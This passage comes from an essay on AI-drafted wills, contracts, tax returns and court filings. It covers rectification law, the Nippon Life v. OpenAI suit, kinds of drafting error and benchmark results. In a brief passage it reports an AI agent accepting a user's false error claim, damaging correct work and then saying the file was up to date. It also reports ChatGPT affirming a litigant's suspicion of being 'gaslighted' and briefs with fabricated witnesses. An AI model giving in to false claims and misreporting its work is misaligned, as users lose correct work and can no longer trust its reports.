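The lower courts ruled for the nephews. Because the will was unambiguous, a 1965 precedent barred them from considering outside evidence. The appeal court remarked that the result did not seem to match what Duke had wanted. The Supreme Court of California held that judges may reform an unambiguous will if clear and convincing evidence proves both that the will contains a mistake in expressing the author's intent at the time of drafting and what the author specifically intended at that time. It sent the case back for the trial court to apply this test.

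A saved prompt could be excellent evidence under the *Duke* test. Suppose Duke had typed, "Everything to my wife, or to the two charities if she isn't alive," and an AI system had written the clause about dying at the same moment. The chat would be strong evidence for both points. If he had mentioned only simultaneous death, the chat would prove neither. It would suggest that he never considered outliving a wife fourteen years younger, and a court applying the test does not consider what he would have wanted if he had thought of it. The court in the 1965 case called such guesses "forbidden conjecture".

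### Whether software can "fail to understand"

Under the *Administration of Justice Act 1982, Section 20*, English courts may also rectify a will, but only if it fails to carry out the testator's intentions because of "a clerical error" or "a failure to understand his instructions". Applicants need the court's permission to apply more than six months after the grant that authorises someone to administer the estate.

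HMRC's *Inheritance Tax Manual*, the UK tax authority's guide for its staff, gives an example of each ground. Typing £50 instead of £500 for a legacy is a clerical error. A solicitor who thinks a client wants to leave property to Y, when the client said X, has failed to understand the client's instructions. Before the Act, courts could strike words out of a will but not insert the right ones.

The cause of the mistake therefore matters. St John's Chambers' *Correcting errors in Wills* (2018) lists three questions that an English judge asks: what the author intended, whether the will fails to carry that out, and whether it fails for one of the two permitted reasons. If the author chose a phrase deliberately but misunderstood its legal effect, the court generally cannot correct the will under section 20.

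It is unclear whether a court could rectify an AI-drafted will under section 20. In *Generated Wills*, Whayman considers programs that assemble documents from a customer's answers. He is not certain that section 20 covers computer-generated wills, because such a program arguably understands nothing and just follows logical instructions. The English law firm B P Collins thinks rectifying an AI-drafted will would be harder, "if not impossible", where no human took the instructions. HMRC also assumes in its manual that a "person" prepared the will.

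Section 20 of the Act leaves more room than these readings suggest, because it does not specify who must fail to understand the instructions. Unlike the older programs, a language model takes instructions in ordinary language and can produce the wrong result from them, much as a hurried solicitor might. If a user typed that the house should go to X and the model's draft left it to Y, refusing a correction because software has no mind would defeat the section's purpose. The opposing argument is that the AI system is only a writing tool, so its user is the drafter, and people cannot misunderstand their own instructions.

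Even on that view, the first ground, clerical error, might help. English courts interpret the term broadly and accept that people who write their own wills can make such errors. In *Marley v Rawlings* (2014), a solicitor accidentally gave a husband and wife each other's wills to sign. The UK Supreme Court treated this as a clerical error and rectified the husband's will. If an AI system inserts a wrong name or figure and the user signs without noticing, that could plausibly count as a clerical error too. A subtler departure from what the user meant, such as a gift that fails if a child dies first, probably could not.

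Ontario law raises a similar problem. Courts there can rectify a will only if its drafter made the mistake, according to The Probater's *Contemplating Potential Implications of AI Generated Wills* (2025), so a judge would have to decide whether the drafter was the user or the software.

B P Collins also doubts that anyone will find a record of what a person who used AI to draft a will wanted. This seems too pessimistic, because chatbots commonly save conversations, whereas homemade wills traditionally came with no notes. The executor still has to know that the chat exists and get access to the account before the provider or the family deletes it. The High Court's decision in *Barrett v Hammond & Ors* shows how such records can help. A will had divided an estate into fifty-two parts, apparently instead of forty-four, and left eight parts with no owner. After the claim began, documents emerged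 that suggested the instructions had been misunderstood, so the claimant could rely on both grounds in section 20.

### Tax returns and court papers

People who sign a filing vouch for its contents. On a US individual tax return, the filer declares under penalty of perjury that they have examined the return and that, to the best of their knowledge and belief, it is true, correct and complete. A filer who lets an AI system complete the return and signs it without reading it has falsely declared that they examined it, even if every figure is right.

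Correcting a tax return is much easier than reforming a contract. The filer sends an amended return on Form 1040-X and doesn't need a judge or another party's agreement. To claim a refund, filers generally have three years from filing or two years from paying the tax, whichever is later. Someone who left out income can usually avoid the 20% penalty for inaccuracy by amending before the IRS contacts them.

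Amending a tax return works less well for changing choices than for correcting facts. A married couple who filed separately can usually switch to a joint return within three years, but a couple who filed jointly cannot switch to separate returns after the filing deadline. If an AI system chose a joint return by default without telling a couple who wanted separate ones, they may be unable to change it for that year.

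Blaming the software rarely helps. Filers can sometimes avoid the penalty by showing that they gave a competent tax adviser all the facts and relied on the advice in good faith. In *Bunney v. Commissioner* (2000), the US Tax Court refused to accept this excuse from a man who blamed his tax-preparation program. His program depended on the data he typed in. A chatbot gives something closer to advice, so a filer who used one could try to distinguish the case, but relying on that argument would be risky.

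Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a person who signs a complaint in a federal lawsuit certifies that, after a reasonable inquiry, they believe the factual claims have or will likely have evidence behind them, the legal arguments are not frivolous, and the suit has no improper purpose such as harassment. This applies to people without lawyers too. *GPT, Esquire* (Pierga, 2026) reports that in January 2026 a federal appeals court declined to punish a self-represented man whom it suspected of citing AI-invented cases, but warned that such litigants must still "shoulder responsibility" for accuracy. Other courts have been stricter, including a Missouri appeals court that ordered a self-represented litigant to pay $10,000 over a frivolous appeal with invented citations.

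Plaintiffs can amend a complaint once without permission, up to 21 days after serving it or 21 days after the defendant's answer or motion to dismiss. After that they need the defendant's consent or the judge's permission, which judges are supposed to give freely when justice requires it. So if an employee wanted their job back but their AI-drafted complaint asked only for money, they could usually add the missing request. In a contested case the judge can even grant relief that the complaint didn't ask for. Delay is riskier, because once the deadline for suing has passed, a plaintiff can generally add a new claim only if it arises from the same events as the original complaint.

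### Who bears the loss

When a court will not correct a document, its user normally bears the loss. An old rule of interpretation can add to that loss. If a contract term is still ambiguous after the court has tried other ways of reading it, the court may choose the reading that is worse for the party who drafted it, because that party could have written more clearly.

The Utah law firm Christensen & Jensen's *Lawyers Still Matter* describes a dispute in which this rule mattered. A manufacturer used AI to write a confidentiality agreement with a business owner, and later appeared to break it. Many of the terms were ambiguous, but the firm considered the business owner lucky because Utah resolves ambiguities against the drafter, which the firm took to be the manufacturer. This is an anecdote from a firm that sells legal drafting, not a reported judgment, but one would expect the AI's user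 to count as the drafter, since the other party had no more control over the wording than if the manufacturer had copied it from a book of forms.

The rule would add to the designer's problem with clause (b), which requires a refund of "fees for unaccepted work". The designer might argue that a deposit pays for reserving time, not for work. If a judge found both readings reasonable, the client's would prevail because the designer supplied the draft. The outcome is less clear when two people write the prompt together, as in Wang's scenario D. Either both are the drafter or neither is, so the rule doesn't settle whose reading prevails.

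A user who loses money this way may try to recover it from the AI provider, but providers write their terms to prevent that. OpenAI's usage policies forbid using its services for tailored legal advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional" (also quoted in AI Law Wiki's *Nippon Life v OpenAI Foundation*). In its general terms of December 2024, OpenAI told users not to treat output as a substitute for professional advice and capped its liability at $100 or the last twelve months' fees, whichever was greater. Local consumer law can override such limits. Where the cap holds, a designer on a free plan who lost the $1,000 deposit could recover at most $100, and only after showing that OpenAI had done something legally wrong.

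By contrast, a designer whose lawyer had written clause (a) against clear instructions could sue for negligence, and the lawyer would probably be insured. For wills, this protection extends to people who never hired the lawyer. In *White v Jones* (1995), two daughters lost their inheritances because a solicitor took too long to prepare their father's new will, and the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, made the solicitor's firm compensate them. Using AI doesn't relieve lawyers of these duties. Pierga notes that the American Bar Association told lawyers in 2024 to review AI output carefully before relying on it. People who use a chatbot directly save the lawyer's fee, but they have no lawyer to sue if the document is wrong.

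### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

A pending case brought by a user's opponent could change what providers owe. In March 2026, the insurer Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in federal court in Chicago over ChatGPT's help to Graciela Dela Torre. She had settled a disability claim against the insurer in January 2024 and given up the right to reopen it. Her lawyer later told her the settlement was final. According to the complaint, she uploaded the lawyer's letters to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", and it answered that she was. She dismissed her lawyers and tried to reopen the case herself. The ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* reports that the insurer counted 21 motions, eight notices and statements and a subpoena, all with ChatGPT's help, followed by a new lawsuit.

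According to the National Law Review's *Lawsuit Alleges AI Chatbot Engages in Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026), the insurer Nippon Life alleges that OpenAI interfered with the settlement contract and helped Dela Torre abuse the court process, and that ChatGPT practised law without a licence. Nippon Life wants $10 million in punitive damages and an order to stop ChatGPT from giving legal advice to individuals.

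In May 2026, OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss the case, arguing that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). It also argues that software which predicts words cannot have the knowledge or intent that the other two claims require. Nippon Life answers that the defendant is OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a company is responsible for the tools it makes.

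Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, thinks OpenAI contradicts itself by also praising ChatGPT as a tool that widens access to justice. But the two positions are compatible, because a book of legal forms helps people go to court without intending anything. Kalish's point about the licensing claim is stronger. Nippon Life relied on a statute aimed at unlicensed individuals, although Illinois has a later one, from 1917, that forbids corporations to provide legal services and seems the obvious one to use against OpenAI. The insurer could therefore lose this claim without the court deciding whether an AI company may offer legal drafting.

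The case was still pending in October 2026. A win for Nippon Life would compensate the insurer for its legal costs but pay Dela Torre nothing, and it might leave people in Illinois with less help from chatbots. But a ruling that ChatGPT practises law could help users, because they could then argue that its maker owes them the care that a lawyer owes a client.

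## How drafts depart from what was meant, and how often

Users can seldom get a court to correct a document, and they are even less likely to get the AI provider to pay for the mistake, so it matters how often drafts go wrong and in what ways.

A departure is a point where a document's legal effect differs from what the user intended. Lists of drafting faults usually compare a contract with the law or with its own terms. *Better Call CLAUSE* (2025), for example, tests models on contracts with planted defects: omissions, misused legal terms, structural flaws and deadlines that break the law. A contract can have none of these defects and still not do what the user intended, so the classification here starts from the user's intent.

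### Nine kinds of departure

Three of the sample clauses come from the designer's contract. *Beyond Accuracy and Surface Fluency* (Narayanan and Singh, 2026) gives the software clause as an example of the problematic language small models produce. The rest are invented.

| Departure | What the user wants | The draft |
|---|---|---|
| Changed condition | The client owns the logo once it is fully paid for | (a) The designer assigns all rights "upon creation" |
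| Contradicted wish | The designer keeps the deposit if either side stops | (b) On termination, the designer refunds fees for unaccepted work |
| Omitted point | A dismissed employee wants the job back as well as lost pay | "Plaintiff asks the Court to award lost wages" |
| Silent default | The designer has not thought about lawsuits over copied logos | (c) The designer gives an uncapped indemnity |
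| Term of art | A man wants his daughter and the two stepsons he raised to share his estate | "I leave my estate to my children in equal shares" |
| Conflicting clauses | A landlord wants the sister who rents the flat to be free to leave | "The tenant may leave at any time" and, four pages later, "The minimum term is twelve months" |
| Wrong jurisdiction | A bakery owner in Los Angeles wants to keep recipes from rivals | "The Employee shall not work for another bakery for one year" |
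| Wrong side | A small firm buying software wants protection if it fails | "Customer agrees to indemnify Provider for claims arising from use" |
| Unwanted change in a later edit | A builder asks for a shorter version of "shall finish by 30 June unless the Owner changes the plans" | "The Builder shall finish by 30 June" |

The kinds overlap. Clause (c), for instance, is a silent default that also favours the wrong side.

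When a draft changes a condition or contradicts a wish, the model has probably used a common clause instead of what the user asked for. Companies that buy creative work often want the rights at once, so a model's training data will include many assignments that take effect "upon creation". Omissions are more likely when the instructions are scattered across several documents. The legal-technology site LawSites describes a test in which AI tools and lawyers had to draft from a template, a term sheet (a list of the agreed terms) and emails. One lawyer took the other party's full details from a screenshot, while every AI draft had incomplete or inaccurate company details. The employee's complaint may have gone wrong for a simpler reason, which is that many such complaints ask for money, so one that asks only for money looks complete.

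A silent default counts as a departure if the user would have wanted something else when asked. The test in which Arbel and Hoffman showed models only a contract's title suggests that models base such defaults on typical deals. Accuracy fell to barely above chance for the agreement between the rapper and the talent agency, which differed from a normal brokerage deal. A one-line request gives a model little more information than a title does, so people with unusual deals will probably get the most unwelcome defaults.

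A model drafting a court filing can add facts the user didn't ask for. In 2026 the New Mexico Supreme Court held a lawyer in contempt over a criminal appeal brief written with ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *NM Supreme Court Holds Lawyer in Contempt Over ChatGPT Brief* (2026), the lawyer admitted that the brief contained testimony from four "wholly fabricated witnesses" and that he had not checked its facts or law before filing. The court fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board.

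A term of art is a word whose legal meaning differs from its ordinary one. In a will, "children" normally excludes stepchildren the will's author never adopted. If a man types "my children" in his request and means to include stepsons he never adopted, the draft repeats his word and the stepsons would normally get nothing. Comparing the draft with the request would not reveal the problem. The model could have caught it only by asking about his family.

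The bakery clause would be ordinary in some US states, but California voids most such clauses and since 2024 has also forbidden employers to include them in employment contracts. A confidentiality clause could protect the recipes lawfully. The model either lacked the bakery's location or followed a pattern from elsewhere. Another sample from Narayanan and Singh names no jurisdiction: "This Agreement shall be governed by applicable law."

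A model is likely to draft for the wrong side when the user doesn't say which party they are, or when the standard clause comes from contracts that the stronger party wrote. The type of client may also matter. Snell (2026), in *Artificial Incompetence?*, gave GPT-4 Turbo thirty standard provisions of a commercial lease and asked how strongly, from 0 to 100, it would advise the tenant to renegotiate each one, varying only the type of tenant. On average, the model scored renegotiation 3 to 4 points higher for companies and nonprofits than for an individual, and for one provision the gap between a small company and an individual was 39 points. The average difference is small, the model is old, and advising on a lease differs from drafting one. Still, most non-expert users are individuals, so the bias would work against them.

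Consumer terms can instead favour the user too much. Narayanan and Singh found that small models writing clauses for businesses that sell to consumers tended to push too much risk onto the customer. One of their samples reads "User waives all legal claims permanently." A web shop owner may have wanted fair terms, or at least enforceable ones. Courts in the EU and the UK generally refuse to apply a consumer term they find unfair and don't replace it with a milder one, so an owner who asked for some protection could end up with none.

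A draft can combine clauses that make sense separately but conflict with each other. Each clause in the landlord's lease is clear, but whether the sister can leave depends on which one a court prefers. Such conflicts are more likely in long documents, where the two clauses may be pages apart.

### Scores for professional quality

Nobody seems to have measured how often these departures reach real users. That would require asking people what they wanted and checking their finished documents against their answers. Most published scores are quality ratings by legal experts, or by AI graders applying legal criteria, on tasks that researchers or lawyers wrote.

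The best-known comparison with lawyers is a September 2025 study by LegalBenchmarks.ai, summarised by LawSites. Its researchers gave 30 drafting tasks from practising lawyers to 13 AI tools and to in-house commercial lawyers with an average of ten years' experience. They used automated scoring and expert reviewers to judge whether each draft was reliable, meaning factually accurate and legally adequate. The lawyers' drafts were reliable 56.7% of the time and the AI tools' drafts 57%. The best tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 73.3% and the best lawyer 70%, a difference of one draft in 30.

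The lawyers and the tools made different mistakes. In tasks with high legal risk, specialised legal tools gave an explicit warning in 83% of their outputs and general-purpose tools in 55%, while the lawyers gave none. One task required a 10% penalty, and every tool wrote 10%, but one lawyer wrote 9%. The lawyers were better than the 2025 AI tools at interpreting what the client wanted and at not conceding points to the other side unnecessarily. Those two skills are the closest the study comes to measuring whether a draft says what the client meant.

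Narayanan and Singh's study, which scores drafts with a rubric called LENS-CRAFT, is larger but covers only small, cheap models. They wrote prompts for 22 types of clause in contracts between businesses, with consumers and with governments. Each prompt targeted one of 34 possible failures. Four models generated clauses from these prompts. The paper reports 8,956 scored clauses, but its counts by risk level add up to 8,869. A panel of three AI models rated every clause from 1 (production-ready) to 5 (highly dangerous) on nine qualities, such as legal soundness, completeness and fair allocation of risk. A clause's overall risk level was its worst rating on any quality.

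Overall, 23.9% of the clauses were production-ready and 22.9% were problematic or potentially unenforceable. The largest group, 36.3%, was ambiguous or risky, and only seven clauses reached the worst level. Results varied widely between models:

| Model | Production-ready | Problematic or worse |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 42.6% | 12.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 13.3% | 25.5% |
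| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 9.3% | 27.9% |

Consumer contracts did worst, with 27.2% of clauses problematic, against 22.0% for contracts between businesses and 19.3% for government contracts.

These figures probably overstate the risk in an ordinary request, because each prompt was designed to provoke a particular failure. The grading is also uncertain. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was one of the graders on the panel that scored its own clauses, though it still came last, and humans reviewed only about a tenth of the outputs. The study did not specify a jurisdiction, so the panel had no single body of law for judging whether a clause was enforceable. AI graders can also be less reliable on drafting than on other legal work. *PLawBench* (2026), a benchmark of practical legal tasks, compared candidate graders with human experts. The grader that agreed most closely with the experts on the other two kinds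 of task was not the best on drafted documents.

The models did relatively well on one of the nine qualities, whether a clause fits the parties' roles and the transaction in the prompt. They did worse on regulation and the allocation of risk. So even small models often write a clause that is relevant to the stated deal but gets the protections wrong, as in clause (c) of the designer's contract.

### From agreed terms to a finished contract

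A few tests come closer to measuring what the user meant because they start with a record of what the document should do. *XLaw-JP-27B* (Shin, 2026) presents an open model for Japanese law and compares it with other systems, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. In one task, each model wrote an entire contract from a term sheet, and a grader checked whether the contract carried out every row. Opus 5.5 scored 97.8%, and the small open models scored between 69% and 83%. The test used only six contracts, and Opus 5.5's score may be inflated because it was also the grader.

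Even if the score is somewhat inflated, it suggests that a leading model rarely contradicts or drops a term it was clearly given. Mistakes like those in clauses (a) and (b) should therefore be less common with the best systems. The test is much weaker evidence about silent defaults, because a term sheet settles many points that a user's short request leaves open.

The same model did much worse at recognising how a clause would affect its client. Shin gave it single clauses offered to a startup and asked for the risks, the points to negotiate and a better version. Opus 5.5 covered 47.5% of the points on grading checklists drawn from the official commentary on Japanese government model contracts. A perfect score would require matching the commentators' priorities, so some of the missed points may not be serious. But a user who has never heard of an indemnity depends on the system to raise the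 subject, and that seems to be the harder task.

The most direct measurement of fidelity concerns smart contracts, which are programs that carry out a deal automatically on a blockchain. In *Measuring Where Intent Gets Lost in Agentic Smart Contract Synthesis*, Goel, Gliozzo and Capponi (2026) had a language model describe each of 600 existing programs in plain English, then had other AI systems write new programs from the descriptions. They replayed transactions through each new program and counted how often it behaved like the original. In the final test, on 500 programs held back for that purpose, new programs written in one go matched the originals 53.9% of the time.

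The study tests what a contract does in particular situations, which is also how intent fidelity works. Its figure does not carry over to ordinary contracts, because a judge can read a vague clause sensibly and a computer cannot. The more useful finding is that much of the intent was missing before drafting began. A system that first questioned a simulated client reached 72.9%, while steps added after the program was written gained at most about one point.

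### Complaints written for people without lawyers

In *Sure, I Can Draft a Complaint! LLM Hallucination in Pro Se Litigation*, Murphy had five OpenAI models write 1,500 court complaints under Massachusetts law. The imagined plaintiffs were tenants whose landlord had interfered with their use of the home, parents seeking to change a custody order, and people injured by someone's negligence. The models worked from thirty short first-person accounts of the kind someone without a lawyer might type, each in ten versions with different names, places and sums.

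The models handled the basic legal structure well. Murphy found that all the complaints from GPT-5 mini stated enough facts to support the claim, though this was an easy test because the stories already contained those facts.

Citations were worse. The share of cited cases that Murphy could not find in a public database ranged from 5.6% for GPT-5.1 to over 30%, though some of them may exist, because the database is incomplete. For every model, an AI checker found that fewer than half of the real citations supported the sentence that cited them. Murphy calls these figures "suspiciously low" and found that the checker sometimes demanded too exact a match. But some errors were clear, such as a complaint that asked for a change to a custody order and cited a case in which the court had expressly declined to consider such a change.

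A citation like that can hurt the person who files it by giving the opponent an argument. It can also cost money. Murphy describes *Jarrus v. Governor of Michigan*, in which self-represented plaintiffs filed a brief written with ChatGPT that cited only real cases. A magistrate judge still ordered them to pay $300 because the brief exaggerated what those cases decided.

Murphy did not test whether each complaint asked the court for what the plaintiff wanted. A complaint could pass all three checks and, like the dismissed employee's, leave out the main request.

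Disputes over AI-drafted contracts, like the one in the Utah law firm's anecdote, are harder to find than disputes over filings. No reported judgment yet seems to depend on a contract clause that an AI system wrote for a non-expert user. This is only weak evidence that such clauses are safe, since a fault in a contract can go unnoticed for years and many people settle or drop their disputes.

### What later edits do

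Most people ask for changes to a first draft, such as a new date, a friendlier tone or fewer pages, and each time the model may also alter something they didn't ask it to change.

A published screenshot of contract software from the vendor Agiloft shows an AI introducing ambiguities when told to "Make mutual" a clause that obliged a service provider to indemnify its client. In the AI's version, the two parties "agree to" indemnify each other, which could be read as a joint promise. The AI also extends the protection to "their subsidiaries", without making clear whose. In the list of breaches that trigger payment, it replaces "the Service Provider" with "either party", so that, read literally, one side might have to pay for the other's breach. A court would probably see what the parties meant, but the original clause did not raise these doubts.

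Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, measured how much models damage documents over many edits. They gave 19 models real documents from 52 fields, including accounting ledgers, recipes and subtitles, with pairs of instructions, the second of which undoes the first. For example, a model might split a ledger into one file per type of expense and then merge the files back in date order. A model that makes no mistakes returns the original, so software can measure any difference from it.

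After ten round trips, or twenty edits, the three best models had corrupted or lost a quarter of the content on average. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best of them, preserved 96.8% after the first round trip but only 80.9% after the tenth. Most of the damage came from a few large failures rather than a steady build-up of small ones. Weaker models mostly deleted content, while the strongest mostly kept it but introduced errors. In a contract, such errors are likely to be harder to notice than deletions, because every clause is still there.

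After twenty edits, GPT-5.4 preserved 91.4% of documents of about 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 words), but only 59.9% of documents ten times as long. The designer's short contract would therefore be at much less risk than a forty-page lease. Giving models tools to edit files and run code did not help in these tests.

These figures are not error rates for contracts. The researchers chose demanding edits that reorganised whole documents, whereas a user often changes a single line. Models are also improving quickly. The scores of OpenAI's models on this test rose from 14.7% to 71.5% within 16 months, and newer models probably do better.

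Users can damage a draft by objecting to a clause that was right. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) tested how AI agents respond to false accusations of error. In one task, a user pasted in a line claiming that an approved exchange rate had moved from 0.92 to 0.88. The company's records gave the rate as 0.92, and the pasted line was not valid evidence of a change. GPT-5.6 Sol had the file altered and reported that it was now up to date. Across the study, GPT-5.6 Sol accepted the false accusation and damaged correct work in about 35% of runs. A designer who misunderstood a good payment clause and complained about it could lose the clause in the same way.

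Automatic corrections can also move a draft away from what the user meant. In the smart-contract study by Goel and colleagues, a step meant to repair security flaws reduced fidelity by 12.8 points, presumably because it made some programs safer by changing what they did.

### How often lawyers get it wrong

Contracts that people write also contain mistakes. Spellbook, a company that sells AI contract software, analysed more than 3,000 agreements that 520 organisations had filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission over two decades. It found drafting issues in 60 percent of them (Carolino, 2026, *Analysis of over 3,000 contracts finds 60 percent had drafting errors*). Larger companies averaged 0.85 errors per contract, and other companies averaged 1.31.

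It is less clear how many of these errors matter. Carolino gives 2.5% as high-risk, meaning that they changed the agreement's meaning in a way that seriously hurt at least one party. Spellbook (2026), in its press release, rates 40% of the issues as high-risk, meaning serious enough to change a clause's meaning or how it operates. The definitions may differ, but the gap is too wide to rely on either figure. Spellbook also has a commercial interest in the result, since it concludes that lawyers need tools like the ones it sells.

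Even so, professional drafting is an imperfect standard, as the lawyers' 56.7% in the LegalBenchmarks.ai study also suggests. But lawyers can ask the client questions before they draft, an advantage that neither number measures. Many non-expert users would never have hired a lawyer and would instead have used a form, an old contract or their own wording. Murphy thinks the AI-written complaints were "vastly better" than anything such a person could produce alone.

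### Can word prediction produce a fitting contract?

The evidence so far concerns how often drafts fail. Mik makes a more general claim, that language models cannot produce a suitable contract except by luck, because of how they work. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A "viable" contract must suit the parties' particular transaction and comply with the law that governs it. Being enforceable is only the minimum.
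2. Whether a clause is suitable depends on the circumstances of the deal. Its words take their meaning from the whole document and from what the parties knew when they made it.
3. A language model chooses words by probability. It learned those probabilities from other texts, before the deal existed.
4. It therefore favours common phrases, while a particular deal may need rare or entirely new ones.
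5. It writes from left to right and cannot plan ahead or go back, so the clauses of a long document may conflict.
6. It has learned how words relate to other words, but not to things in the world, so it does not understand what "delivery" or "possession" means.
7. It can therefore imitate a contract, but it cannot work out what this transaction needs.

Mik supports the sixth step by retelling a thought experiment by the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. Two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns and starts answering in place of one of them. It can keep up small talk, but it has never seen anything the words refer to. In Bender and Koller's telling, the octopus is found out when the person it is messaging meets a bear and needs advice on making a weapon from sticks.

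Mik's account of a viable contract is sound and matches the idea of intent fidelity used here. Spencer Williams's experiment with GPT-4 did not settle whether AI drafts meet that standard. Williams judged that the sample contracts were often enforceable, but Mik objects that an enforceable contract may still not suit the people who sign it. Williams used imagined deals, so no real party could confirm that the contracts fitted.

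The argument goes wrong between the third step and the fourth, because a model's probabilities also depend on the user's request. In Mik's own example, a model will probably finish "my favorite color is" with "blue". If the user has just written that everything in their house is green, "green" becomes more likely. Facts about a deal can also make an unusual clause the probable one. Shin's term-sheet results suggest that strong models now use such facts reliably, at least when someone has written them down in order.

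The claim about planning no longer describes current systems well. They can work through a problem before answering, then reread and revise a finished draft. Laban and colleagues found that repeated editing introduces errors of its own, but those errors aren't caused by an inability to go back.

A user's practical concern is whether a model applies the word "delivery" correctly to new facts. Whether it understands the word as a person does is a philosophical question that these studies cannot answer. Shin reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 171 out of 175 on the multiple-choice part of Japan's 2026 bar examination, while successful human candidates averaged 126.2. Unlike a client, an exam supplies all the relevant facts, but the score is still hard to reconcile with Mik's view that models cannot apply the law to concrete problems.

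A weaker version of Mik's point about common phrases is true, because models do fall back on the usual pattern when they lack information. Giving them more information reduces the problem. The designer could have avoided clause (c) by telling the system to limit any payment for lawsuits to the $2,000 fee, but would first have had to realise that the contract needed to deal with lawsuits.

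## Whether language models read clauses as people and courts do

Users who cannot spot a bad clause themselves can ask a language model to check the draft, for example by restating it in plain language or explaining what happens if the client never pays. Such a check depends on how the model reads the clauses. If the model misreads the refund clause, clause (b) of the designer's contract, as protecting the deposit, it will report no problem, and the designer will sign with more confidence than before.

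Asking a second model helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Corbo (2026) warns in *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* that legal institutions that all rely on the same algorithm will share its errors.

Reading a contract involves at least three tasks. Finding means locating the clause on a subject, such as logo ownership. Entailment means deciding whether the contract makes a statement true, such as "the client can own the logo before paying for it". Application means deciding whether a disputed term covers particular facts, such as whether a client who emailed "nice, keep going" has accepted the work. Models have become good at finding and entailment, but application is harder, and people often disagree about it too.

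### Finding clauses and working out what follows from them

CUAD, the Contract Understanding Atticus Dataset, tests how well models find clauses in contracts. Lawyers and law students marked 510 commercial contracts for 41 kinds of clause, such as caps on liability and transfers of intellectual property. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published the dataset in 2021. When they set their best model to catch 80% of the marked passages, only 44% of the passages it flagged were correct.

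ContractNLI, which Yuta Koreeda and Christopher Manning published the same year, tests models on 607 confidentiality agreements and 17 fixed statements. For each pair, a model must decide whether the agreement entails the statement, contradicts it or does not mention it, and must identify the passages that support its answer.

Suppose an agreement's only relevant clause is this invented one: "The Recipient shall not disclose Confidential Information to anyone except employees who need it to evaluate the Project." Three of the dataset's statements, slightly reworded, would have these answers:

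| Statement | Answer | Why |
|---|---|---|
| The recipient may share some confidential information with some of its employees | Entailed | The exception allows it |
| The recipient may share some confidential information with outside advisers | Contradicted | Advisers are not employees, so the ban applies |
| The recipient may keep some confidential information after returning the rest | Not mentioned | The clause covers disclosure only |

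Koreeda and Manning found that bans with exceptions, like this one, were part of what made the task hard for the models of 2021.

LegalBench, a larger collection from 2023, includes shortened versions of both datasets. It has 162 tasks in six categories of legal reasoning (Posner and Saran, *Judge AI*, 2026). On 13 October 2026, Claude Fable 5 led Vals AI's public ranking, *LegalBench* (2026), with 88.56%, and the next ten models were within two points. Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 87.03%, so top scores have barely risen in a year. Either the remaining questions are very hard or some official answers are debatable. The overall score averages many kinds of legal question, so it does not give the error rate for a clause in a freelancer's contract.

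LegalBench's questions come from experts, but non-expert users ask in their own words and may be upset. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* tested whether this changes models' answers by rewriting LegalBench scenarios as a calm layperson might describe them and as a distressed one might. Of three frontier models, at least one gave almost the same answers regardless of the wording, but the wording significantly affected others. Users can't easily tell which kind of model they are using.

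Models can also quote the clause that supports their answer. Users can then confirm that the clause exists, but the quote is weaker evidence of how the model reached its answer. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) used ContractNLI and three sets of court cases to test whether models' answers depend on the legal material they cite. The models, most of them small by current standards, cited material more often than their answers depended on it.

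### Judges who ask chatbots what words mean

The best-known attempts to use chatbots for the third task, application, come from an American judge. In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Co.* (2024), a landscaper had dug a pit and built a retaining wall to put an in-ground trampoline in a family's garden (Colorado Lawyer, 2026). A girl hurt herself on it, and the family sued him. His insurance covered claims arising from "landscaping", and his insurer refused to pay.

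Judge Kevin Newsom of the federal appeals court in Atlanta asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping". Its answer, which Corbo reproduces, described changing the visible features of land for "aesthetic or practical purposes", for instance by planting trees or installing paths and water features. Newsom reported this in a concurrence, a separate opinion by a judge who agrees with the result, so ChatGPT's answer did not determine the outcome.

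Newsom argued mainly that models can predict how ordinary people use words because they learn from an enormous range of writing, from novels to "gossip rags and comment threads". He also valued openness, and published his questions and the answers, whereas judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another. He conceded some weaknesses. For example, when asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described only the sled, although in some regions the word also means a knitted cap.

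Later that year, the outcome of *United States v. Deleon* depended on whether a robber who threatens someone with a gun has "physically restrained" them. Newsom asked chatbots for the ordinary meaning of that phrase. This time he described the models more modestly, as an aid to use alongside dictionaries.

*Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?* (Waldon, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) lists similar examples from other judges in Colombia, India and Pakistan. Arbel and Hoffman cite a December 2025 survey in which 61.6% of the US federal judges who responded had used an AI tool in their judicial work. That figure covers every kind of task, so the share who have asked a model what a contract means is probably much lower.

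Scher (2026) argues that when a judge consults a model, it may count as an ex parte communication, in which a judge discusses a case with someone while the parties are absent. Judicial ethics rules generally forbid such communications. Publishing the exchange, as Newsom did, makes it less secret, but the parties still see it too late to respond.

### Generative interpretation

In *Generative Interpretation* (2024), Arbel and Hoffman made the fullest case for consulting models about what contracts mean, two years before their experiment with hidden clauses. They took disputed terms from real lawsuits and asked several models, including versions of GPT, Llama and Claude, what the terms meant in context.

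They also tried to measure how well each possible meaning fitted. A language model can turn a phrase into an embedding, a list of numbers that places it close to phrases with similar meanings. Posner and Saran report that in a dispute over whether an insurance policy's reference to a "flood" applied, "heavy rainfall" was numerically closer to the term than "burst pipe" was. If two rival meanings were about equally close, a judge could treat that as a sign of ambiguity.

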